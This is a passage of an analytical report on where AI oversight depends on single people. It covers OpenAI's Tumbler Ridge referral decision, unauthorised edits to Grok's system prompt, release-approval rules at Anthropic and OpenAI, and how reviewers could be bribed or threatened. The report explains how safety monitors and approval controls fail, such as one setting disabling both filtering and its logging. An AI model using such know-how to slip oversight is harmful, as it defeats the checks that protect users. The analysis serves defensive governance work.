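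Other outlets that relayed the Journal's report differ on who decided not to alert the police. Fortune (2026) reports that the group of staff who debated the question made the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also reports that company leaders made the decision, after some employees saw signs of real-world violence and urged them to alert the authorities.

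If the dozen employees decided together, one person's mistake might not have settled the outcome, but if one leader could reject their advice, that leader was a chokepoint for a false pass, however many people took part in the debate.

The rule they were applying may have mattered more than either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning. On February 26, OpenAI said that changes it had since made would have sent the content to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). If that is right, the same reviewers would have referred the same messages under a different rule. The analyst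 should therefore find out who wrote the threshold and who could make an exception to it.

OpenAI made its statement with the benefit of hindsight, and a looser threshold has drawbacks. The company had defended its stricter policy by arguing that broader alerts could cause unintended harm, presumably in cases such as police arriving at the home of someone who was writing fiction. Whoever sets the threshold decides how to balance false alarms against missed threats for every user.

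EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the husband of one of the victims. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended a referral and that the company rejected the recommendation twice. The complaint also alleges that concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation influenced the decision. OpenAI denies this and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved. The court has not ruled on the company's liability.

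If there were two rejections, it matters whether different people made them. Someone not involved in the first decision would have provided at least some check on it. If the same person decided both times, the second recommendation gave that person a chance to reconsider but gave no one else the power to correct the mistake.

The ban didn't end the risk, because the shooter had another account. OpenAI found information tied to that account after the shooter's identity became public, and gave it to the police. Its February letter to Canadian officials described looser criteria for referrals and plans to deal directly with the country's authorities. It also described work on spotting people who return after a ban, which could give OpenAI a way to reopen a closed case. Altman apologised to the town in April for OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

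Outsiders have struggled to check the original judgement. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In December, a federal judge ruled that most of the chats could become public, with specific guidance about weapons and explosives redacted. Others could use the chats to judge whether the danger looked imminent, but they would also need OpenAI's internal messages to learn who could have overruled the decision.

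### Changes to code and settings

Alert reviewers decide how to respond to a system's behaviour, while some engineers, like P in the earlier worked example, can change that behaviour directly.

At Anthropic, people usually review ordinary code before it enters the shared codebases. A Claude model also checks for errors, security weaknesses and differences between what a change is meant to do and what it does, and automatic tests check that certain security rules still hold. The February report states that human review covers the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. An analyst should ask what checks apply to the rest. An employee who wants access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, needs a second employee's approval. The section on redesign covers this type of rule.

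Many consequential changes involve little code, such as editing a line in a prompt, adding a command to the list that agents can run without asking, or exempting a group of users from a filter. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe the mechanisms that enforce such rules, including access controls, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes, but do not specify who writes the rules. They also note that code reviewers judge changes one at a time. A reviewer might approve twenty small exemptions that are each reasonable without anyone having decided that they are safe together.

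One setting can disable both a safeguard and the means of noticing that it is off. This caused the eleven-month gap in biological weapons filtering on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. A reviewer waiting for those flags would have seen nothing wrong. In a fault tree, the blocking and the review of flags would look like two safeguards, but the setting was a common cause that removed both. For each such setting, the analyst should identify who can switch it on, who else has to agree and who is told when it changes.

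### Two changes to Grok's instructions

The two clearest public examples of one person changing a live AI system involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In both cases, the person edited the system prompt, the text a developer adds to every conversation to tell the model how to behave. A new system prompt takes effect without retraining, so an edit can reach all of a chatbot's users almost immediately.

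In February 2025, users who got Grok to display its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had made the change believing it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out. The employee was a chokepoint for adding the instruction, and users prompted the correction quickly because Grok would reveal its prompt to people who asked.

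The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, when somebody modified the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Users soon noticed Grok bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement the next day that the change was unauthorised, violated company policies and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one circumvented it.

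The employee who changed the prompt in February had not asked for confirmation. By May, xAI had a review process, but at least one person could still change the live prompt without going through it. A map based on xAI's written procedure would have wrongly shown that every prompt change required two people.

The company did not name the person responsible for the May change or explain the motive. No public evidence shows that an outsider bribed, threatened or otherwise pressured anyone in either case. The incidents show that one insider could change what Grok told the public, but we can learn little from them about how easily an outsider could have made an insider do it.

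After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could examine every change. It also promised to add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did publish prompts, and in early July 2025 a new line in them told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, the Grok account on X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the line. The company later attributed the behaviour to an update in the code that supplied the bot with instructions and context, not to the underlying language model. The update had been live for 16 hours.

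Publishing the prompt let outsiders see one suspicious instruction, but it doesn't reveal everything the surrounding code adds to the prompt. The monitoring promise looks weaker, because even if the team was working as planned, harmful answers continued for much of a day on one of the most visible accounts on X.

It is harder to tell whether xAI followed its mandatory review rule. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, so a second person may have approved it without foreseeing the result. In its explanation, xAI did not say who had reviewed the change. An investigator with access to the company could check the approval record for that update, then ask an engineer to try publishing a harmless prompt change without a reviewer.

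## Tracing who approves a release

xAI did not disclose who had reviewed the July change to Grok, but some developers publish rules on who approves a new model. An analyst should read these rules to learn who can approve a release alone, who can block one alone, who can reverse the decision, and who appoints and dismisses each of these people. Appointments matter because someone who can replace an approver may be able to get a different answer.

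The verb that describes a person's role matters because someone who must approve a release can stop it, while someone who only reviews it or makes a recommendation can't. Someone the company notifies afterwards can at most ask for a reversal.

### Anthropic's two signatures

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current. In that version, the chief executive and the RSO "make the ultimate determination" on risk reports and on the plans that follow from them. This most naturally means that both must agree, so either can block a release but neither can approve one alone. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. If the chief executive's view prevails in practice, the RSO has only an advisory role.

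It is less clear who signs off on a release between risk reports. The RSO's listed duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", and that item does not mention the chief executive, so such a release might need both signatures or only the RSO's. The approval records for the last few releases would show which. If Anthropic starts using a significantly riskier model internally between reports, it has to explain in the next report, possibly months later, how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

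The RSO also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", some of which determine who else votes. For example, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust vote only if the comparison with other developers' risks "plays a major role" in the decision, which Anthropic doesn't define. If the RSO wrongly decided that the comparison didn't play a major role, the report would need two approvals instead of four.

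On November 9, Anthropic published a system card in which it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold for automated AI research, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in a stock market filing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole.

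But outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but no single model has, it seems to be up to the RSO to judge whether the requirement applies. Experts can also reasonably disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

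The chief executive and the RSO also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and changed its definition of the automated research threshold in April and July. The July version makes clear that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make it far faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says it made the changes because the threshold has been hard to define, which is plausible. But the two people who apply the rule also propose its wording, so a great deal depends on how closely the board examines each change.

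The signers' judgement matters more now than under the original policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. The current version calls for a reasoned argument that the benefits justify the risks, and the signers decide whether that argument is good enough.

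### OpenAI's single decision-maker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives "all final decisions" to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to deploy a model and whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which cannot "filibuster". An analyst should check that no later version has replaced this one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with newer laws in California and the European Union, still refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who approves deployments.

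The SAG has several members, but its chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so leadership may receive one person's recommendation when the members disagree. Leadership appoints the chair and the members. Members serve for one year, so leadership can drop a persistent dissenter without dismissing anyone. Short terms also limit how long a compromised chair could do harm, since OpenAI expects the chair to rotate.

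The chair may have more power earlier in the process. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes "the final determination". A chair who wrongly decided that a model wasn't covered could exempt it from the required tests. Leadership would then have no test report to read, and might not know that anyone had considered the question. The chair could therefore be a chokepoint for this kind of false pass, even though the SAG only advises on releases.

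OpenAI's approval rule is also looser than Anthropic's for decisions that rely on the risks competitors pose. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. The rule doesn't require the board's approval, so the chief executive or a designee could accept an argument that would need four approvals at Anthropic.

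The board can "reverse a decision" afterwards. It works partly through a Safety and Security Committee. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes the committee as a four-person panel with authority to halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted one. The Preparedness Framework doesn't specify how many of the four members must agree.

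The table compares the two sets of written rules. Where the rules don't cover a point, it lists the usual corporate arrangement and marks it as an assumption.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can approve alone | Nobody, if both must sign; possibly the RSO between reports | The chief executive or a designee |
| Can block alone | The chief executive; the RSO | The chief executive or a designee; the board's safety committee, acting as a group |
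| Can reverse an approval | The board (assumed) | The board |
| Appoints and dismisses the safety officials | Not stated for the RSO | The chief executive or a designee appoints the SAG |
| Appoints and dismisses the chief executive | The board (assumed) | The board (assumed) |
| Must agree if the case leans on competitors' risks | The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the trust | The chief executive or a designee |

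Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less detail for such a table. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned approval of its plans for dangerous capabilities to corporate governance bodies, and named three internal councils as examples. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, left release decisions to a leadership team. xAI's 2025 framework provided for individual owners of particular risks. Later versions may be more specific. A council or leadership team might vote, or its chair might decide alone after hearing the other members, so an analyst should record the number of deciders as unknown until the voting rule is known. A risk owner whose conclusion nobody else checks is a chokepoint for that risk.

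### When two signatures are one judgement

Anthropic's arrangement protects against one bad decision only if the RSO and the chief executive would each refuse a release that the other wanted. The policy describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" but doesn't specify who designates the RSO or who can end the designation. If the chief executive can do both, a chief executive determined to release an unsafe model could replace an RSO who refused. That would make the chief executive a chokepoint for false passes, but not the RSO, who cannot replace the chief executive.

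Replacing the RSO would take time, however, and the board and senior staff would probably ask why the RSO had left in the week of a release. A second signature from a subordinate therefore offers some protection, mostly by making it harder to override an objection quietly. It offers much less if the RSO anticipates the conflict and signs to avoid it.

A chief executive with many other duties may also rely on the RSO and sign whatever the RSO has signed, in which case the RSO is the chokepoint.

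A simple calculation shows how quickly dependence weakens the second signature. Suppose that each signer, judging independently, would wrongly approve 10% of unsafe models and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that the RSO forms an independent view in some cases and copies the chief executive in the rest. If the RSO copies in a share d of cases, the chance that both approve an unsafe model is:

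0.1 × (d + (1 − d) × 0.1)

| How often the RSO copies the chief executive | Unsafe model approved | Safe model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 19% |
| Half the time | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

An RSO who copies the chief executive's decision half the time provides half the protection against false passes that a fully independent one would. The true protection could be lower, because an RSO is most likely to defer when the chief executive cares most about the release. The last column shows that independence also stops more safe models, because two careful people will block more of them than one.

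Approval records can help test whether two signers decide independently. Two independent signers who are each wrong 10% of the time should disagree in 18% of cases. They would have about a 2% chance of agreeing on 20 decisions in a row, so an unbroken record of agreement would suggest that they are not independent. But if each were wrong only 2% of the time, that chance would be about 45%. They may also settle disagreements in conversation before anyone writes anything down. A record of agreement is therefore a reason to ask more questions, not proof that one signer follows the other.

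The most useful questions are about what happens before anyone signs. Does the RSO write down a conclusion before hearing the chief executive's? Does the RSO read the test results or only the report? Who sets the RSO's pay, and does any of it depend on the company's growth? When did the RSO last refuse or delay something, and did that decision stand? It also matters whether the RSO is a co-founder, since Anthropic's seven co-founders share control of a special class of stock and would probably be harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee. The same questions apply to the SAG's chair at OpenAI, although OpenAI can release a model without the chair's agreement.

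Both signers can also face the same pressure without either depending on the other. Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, and delaying a model could now lower its share price. If both signers own a lot of stock, the price is a common cause that could affect both decisions.

### Whether a board can reverse the decision

A board's power to reverse a release is useful only if the board hears of the problem, judges it independently and can enforce its decision. Anthropic's board normally receives a risk report only after the executives have approved it, so a dangerous model could already be in use by the time the directors read the report.

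The board isn't fully separate from the executives either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The co-founders' special stock carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust can therefore change who oversees the chief executive, but this is a slow way to stop a particular release.

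The trust's position has grown stronger since Anthropic designed it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and three later. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, an analyst should not count the trust as an independent safeguard against a decision that both the founders and most of the staff support.

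In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). People still dispute the reasons for the dismissal, and it was not a decision about a particular model, but it shows that directors with the formal power to make a decision may be unable to enforce it if the staff and investors the company depends on refuse to accept it.

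OpenAI has since made its safety committee more independent. Altman left the committee in 2024, and agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 made Kolter's role a formal condition of the company's restructuring. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and can attend the for-profit board's meetings as an observer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Without staff, its four members would depend mainly on what the company's employees chose to tell them.

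A decision to pause releases can be as easy to reverse as a decision to approve one. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, describes Anthropic's recent actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. The policy in force two days later contained no procedure for ending such a pause. Unless Anthropic has adopted a separate rule, the chief executive and the RSO could presumably end the pause without asking the board. The announcement concerned general release, so an analyst should also ask who can still approve a limited release or wider internal use.

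### Staff turnover at OpenAI in 2026

Written rules can stay the same while the people who carry them out change. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

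In both accounts, senior staff each lead the work on a particular danger, but the accounts disagree on whether a preparedness team still exists. For a map of chokepoints, the team's name matters less than how its findings reach the SAG. The head of safety can't easily suppress a finding if each lead sends findings directly to the SAG. But if the head of safety combines them into one summary, they can cause a false pass by leaving something out, as S could in the earlier worked example. OpenAI has not published enough to tell which route it uses.

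A single preparedness team could have had the same weakness, because its head could also have controlled what left the team. So the reorganisation may not have created a chokepoint, even if the Financial Times was right. TNW presents arguments for and against dividing the work. Specialists who work beside the engineers may spot problems sooner, and a central team can file warnings and forget them. But with divided work, nobody may see the whole picture, and specialists who belong to the product teams may find it harder to object.

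Some evidence suggests that the process still worked. In early August, after the reported change, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. OpenAI has not disclosed who made that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from a reliable procedure or from one person who happened to insist on it.

Turnover makes the map harder to keep current. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety, left in July. Dylan Scandinaro ran preparedness for about five months before moving to work on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, so an analyst should check whether anyone holds that post now.

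David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. A successor may lack the experience to notice an omission, or the standing to insist on including an awkward result. But a resignation can also draw outside attention to a problem that colleagues had failed to correct. An analyst should compare the last reports a departing author worked on with the first ones that follow, to see whether any kind of evidence has disappeared.

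### The case for one accountable decider

A developer might reasonably want one person to make the final decision. One person can act quickly if someone discovers at night that a live model is dangerous and a committee can't meet until morning. OpenAI lets the SAG's chair coordinate an immediate response with leadership when a severe risk develops suddenly. Responsibility is also clearer with one person, who knows that no one else will share the blame and so probably has more reason to read the evidence carefully. If eight people approve a release, each may assume that another has checked the chemistry results, and nobody has to answer for the mistake.

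The main objection is that one person is easier to capture. Somebody who wants an unsafe model released needs to bribe, threaten or mislead only that person. Capture can also be legal and gradual. A chief executive who hears from investors and large customers every day, and from the safety team once a month, may come to see the risks as the investors do. One person's expertise is also limited, and few people can judge virology, hacking and automated research equally well.

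Clear responsibility does little to stop a decision-maker who has been bribed or threatened. The prospect of blame may make a careless person more careful, but someone whose family is in danger may accept the blame. People also can't blame the decision-maker unless they know who it was. OpenAI lets its chief executive designate someone else to make the final decision. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but does not promise to name that person.

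Speed is a much stronger reason to let one person stop a model than to let one person release one. If someone wrongly withdraws a model, users lose access until colleagues restore it, but if someone wrongly approves a model that helps a user make a weapon, withdrawing it the next day may be too late. Responsibility can also be clear without sole control, because a company can name one person who must answer for a release and still require somebody else's consent before that person approves it.

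## Estimating exposure to bribery, threats and legal pressure

Once an analyst knows who is decisive, the next step is to estimate each person's exposure, or how easily an outsider could identify, reach and pressure them. A chief executive who can single-handedly release a model may still be far harder to bribe than the freelance biologist who tested it.

Ditz and colleagues come closest to a theory of this exposure. They examine human oversight with STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of attack on software. They put bribery and coercion under "repudiation", in which somebody carries out a forbidden operation and exploits gaps in the records. They treat bribery as an attack on an overseer's intentions, because self-interest replaces the aim of reducing risk. They treat coercion as an attack on self-control, and they classify a stolen login the same way because the system records the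 thief's actions as the overseer's.

The paper is conceptual, with no data on bribed or threatened overseers and no estimate of how common they are. Ditz and colleagues suggest that practitioners assess how easy each attack would be and how much damage it could do. A map of chokepoints already covers much of the potential damage, so practitioners mostly need to estimate how easy each attack would be.

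### Turning exposure into questions

Before anyone can bribe or threaten a reviewer, they have to find one. Developers publish the names of their chief executives and sometimes of their safety officials, but rarely of the people who grade tests or read alerts. Professional profiles and acknowledgements can identify some of these people, especially in a small scientific field. Names alone may not be enough, because someone who wants to change the labels on one topic gains little from a list of ten thousand annotators unless it also shows who works on that topic.

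The next question is what the person earns relative to the value of the decision. A crude formula helps:

smallest tempting bribe = chance of being caught × what the person would lose

Suppose a freelance annotator earns $6,000 a year from a platform, would lose a year of that income if caught taking a bribe, and puts the chance of being caught at 10%. The expected loss is $600. For an employee who earns $200,000, would lose five years' pay and puts the chance at 30%, it is $300,000. Most people would refuse a bribe of either size because of conscience, loyalty or the risk of prison, which this formula leaves out. The expected loss is therefore a minimum estimate of the bribe needed, to be compared with what the decision is worth to somebody else. A criminal who wants to keep using a flagged account might pay $600 but not $300,000, while a government might pay either.

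Exposure to bribery also depends on who can trace a decision. A bribe is riskier to accept if the company can trace a bad decision to the person who made it. But the briber also wants to check that the person kept the bargain, which is why secret ballots make votes hard to buy. An annotator's label normally stays inside the developer's or vendor's systems, so a briber would mostly have to take the annotator's word for it. A briber can check a release decision because the release is public, and a user who bribes the person reviewing an alert on their account can see whether the account still works a week later.

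Finally, the analyst should ask who protects the person. An employee can usually turn to a manager, a security department and company lawyers, while a freelancer may have only a support form. Protection is also weaker for people who would have to leave the country if they lost their job, and for those whose relatives live somewhere the attacker has power. A good salary gives little protection against threats unless some of it pays for security.

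### Leaked names and sold accounts

No widely reported case involves an outsider bribing or threatening an annotator or red-teamer to corrupt a judgement about an AI model, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Nobody involved in a successful bribe has a reason to report it, and a vendor that catches a worker entering false labels may dismiss the worker for cheating without asking whether somebody paid for the labels. There is public evidence, however, that outsiders could find these workers.

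In 2025, the data-labelling company Scale AI turned out to have kept details of thousands of its contractors in Google Docs that anyone could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, spreadsheets listed personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Other files recorded pay disputes and named contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned". Such files are more dangerous than a list of names because they show who has a grievance and how to contact them. The documents also described confidential projects for Scale AI's customers, so a reader might have been able to tell what some contractors worked on.

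The following year, attackers breached Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software tool that Mercor and thousands of other companies used. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

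Accounts of the breach's scale differ. Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes a lawsuit alleging that the attack exposed more than 40,000 people. Both could be true, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions and lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. A screenshot might show which project a contractor was working on, which a list of names would not.

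According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access from March 24 to March 30. Mercor emailed its experts about an investigation in early April, but didn't tell the affected ones what the intruder had downloaded until late June. It then offered them two years of credit monitoring, which helps against identity theft but not against bribery or threats. Mercor said that the damage to customers' information was limited because many customers run the work on their own platforms, but this would not have hidden the workers' identities.

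An outsider may be able to buy an annotator's account instead of approaching the annotator. Business Insider reported in 2025 that people were buying and selling accounts on annotation platforms through Facebook groups. Most buyers presumably want the wages, perhaps because the platform doesn't accept workers from their country. But a bought account lets a stranger label data under the name of somebody the vendor has vetted. If the developer gives more weight to labels from workers with good records, the buyer's labels get that extra weight too.

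### Spies, impostors and threats at the developers

The developers' own staff are better protected than annotators, but they attract more capable adversaries. On October 13, 2026, the FBI announced that it had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes the device as a $14 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. In *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, Goswami (2026) argues that the speed and publicity of the arrest showed how high the stakes are for the US government as well as the developers.

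The motive is unclear. Prosecutors had not charged the engineer with foreign espionage, and the government had not said whether he acted alone, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). If the allegation is true, the hidden microphone would not itself have changed any decision, but recordings of executive meetings could reveal who really decides and who has doubts, which would increase the exposure of everybody in the room.

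In the stock market filing for its November listing, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These risks call for different checks, because vetting may catch an impostor but can't predict whether someone will threaten an honest employee years later.

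Outsiders who advise on AI are targets too. The security company Proofpoint found that a China-aligned group posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal AI policy experts' logins (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). An outside reviewer who regularly exchanges drafts with Anthropic might find such a message ordinary. A thief with the reviewer's login could read confidential evidence or send comments in the reviewer's name.

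Most known insider cases at technology companies concern theft. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, for example, describes the indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to places including Iran. These cases show that insiders can work with outsiders or act on their own, but not how often anyone has tried to bribe someone to influence a safety decision.

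At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of both acts. The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman.

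*Man charged with attempted murder over attack on home*, a copy of a BBC report, describes a document the suspect allegedly carried, which listed the names and addresses of board members, chief executives and investors at several AI companies. These are the people whom public documents identify as powerful. Nothing suggests that the list included anybody who grades tests or reads alerts. Being little known seems to have protected people in those roles, at least from this kind of attacker.

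Ordinary employees have also had to take precautions. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a reported threat from someone previously associated with a protest group. Wired reported that the company also asked them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo.

An analyst should ask who gains from a false pass and who gains from a false block, because the likely attackers may be completely different. People who want to misuse a model or profit from it would generally want a false pass. The alleged attacker at Altman's home had written about AI causing human extinction. No public account describes a demand for a particular decision, but someone with those views who made one would want a model stopped, which could lead to a false block.

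### Bribes and threats in comparable jobs

Other technology companies offer better-documented examples. US prosecutors said two Twitter employees helped Saudi Arabia obtain information about the site's users in 2014 and 2015. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed relations with prominent users in the Middle East, so meeting officials was part of his job. A Saudi official gave him a luxury watch and later sent money to a relative's bank account in Lebanon. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and of other crimes. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, roughly the value of the watch and the payments.

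The other man, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who kept the site running. Prosecutors allege that he looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts, although his work gave him no reason to. After Twitter confronted him, he flew to Saudi Arabia and never stood trial.

The case applies quite well to engineers and people who review alerts at AI companies, who may also see private conversations that a government would like to read. A state may not have to pay them much, since $242,000 was probably no more than a couple of years' pay for a skilled employee in San Francisco. The case applies less well to decisions about a model's safety. The official could check that the information was real, but someone who paid a red-teamer to overlook a weakness would find it hard to tell whether the red-teamer had found one.

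Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' details so that they could impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. The criminals also demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest. The breach affected 69,461 people, and Coinbase estimated it would cost $180 million to $400 million. In a later lawsuit, customers alleged that one agent at an outsourcing company in India had received about $200 for each photograph of a customer's record. Indian police arrested a former support agent in December 2025.

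The Coinbase case is the best available comparison for annotators and for alert reviewers who work for an outsourcing company. The agents had modest wages, a remote employer and access to something worth far more than their pay. Coinbase's monitoring had detected some of the improper access months earlier, and the company had dismissed the people involved. But it treated the incidents as separate and only later connected them to one campaign. A developer that dismisses annotators one by one for bad labels could make the same mistake.

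The comparison with the Coinbase agents has limits. Bribing one agent is enough there, because even a single copied customer record is useful. Changing how a model behaves may take many false labels, and if three people label each item, the briber may need to pay two of them. An alert reviewer who can close cases alone is closer to the Coinbase agents, because one corrupt decision immediately helps the user the alert is about.

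The closest case to coercion of a safety decision is the threats against Facebook's moderators in Kenya. The moderators worked in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company, and removed posts from Ethiopia. In sworn statements for a lawsuit against Facebook's owner, Meta, they said the Oromo Liberation Army, an Ethiopian rebel group, had threatened them and told them to stop removing its posts. One moderator said he had received a message listing his and his colleagues' names and addresses, and had since been afraid to visit relatives in Ethiopia. According to the statements, Sama at first accused moderators of inventing the threats, but later investigated and moved one of them to a safe house. These accounts are not court findings.

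On this evidence, the moderators were exposed in nearly every way. The rebels knew who they were and could see whether the posts stayed up. The moderators were outsourced workers with relatives the rebels could reach, and their employer doubted them when they asked for help. An AI company's reviewers could be similarly exposed if they ban accounts belonging to an armed group or a gang. The case is less relevant to red-teamers, whose findings don't usually take anything away from a particular person outside the company.

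The comparison also suggests that an analyst should look at where reviewers and their families live. A company might hire people from a conflict zone because they speak the language and understand the threats in it, but the same background makes them easier to pressure. If only one reviewer handles that language, the most exposed person may also be a chokepoint.

Some criminals already combine online extortion with in-person operatives. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes thousands of messages from a gang that directed operatives based in the United States. The FBI had separately warned that the gang's members were posing as IT staff to gain access to law firms' computers. The messages also discuss kidnapping executives, but they mix records of real extortion with boasts and abandoned plans, and Martin could not establish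 whether anyone had tried the most extreme schemes. Like law firms, AI companies hold secrets they will pay to protect, but there is no public sign that this gang has approached an AI company.

### Lawful scrutiny and coercion

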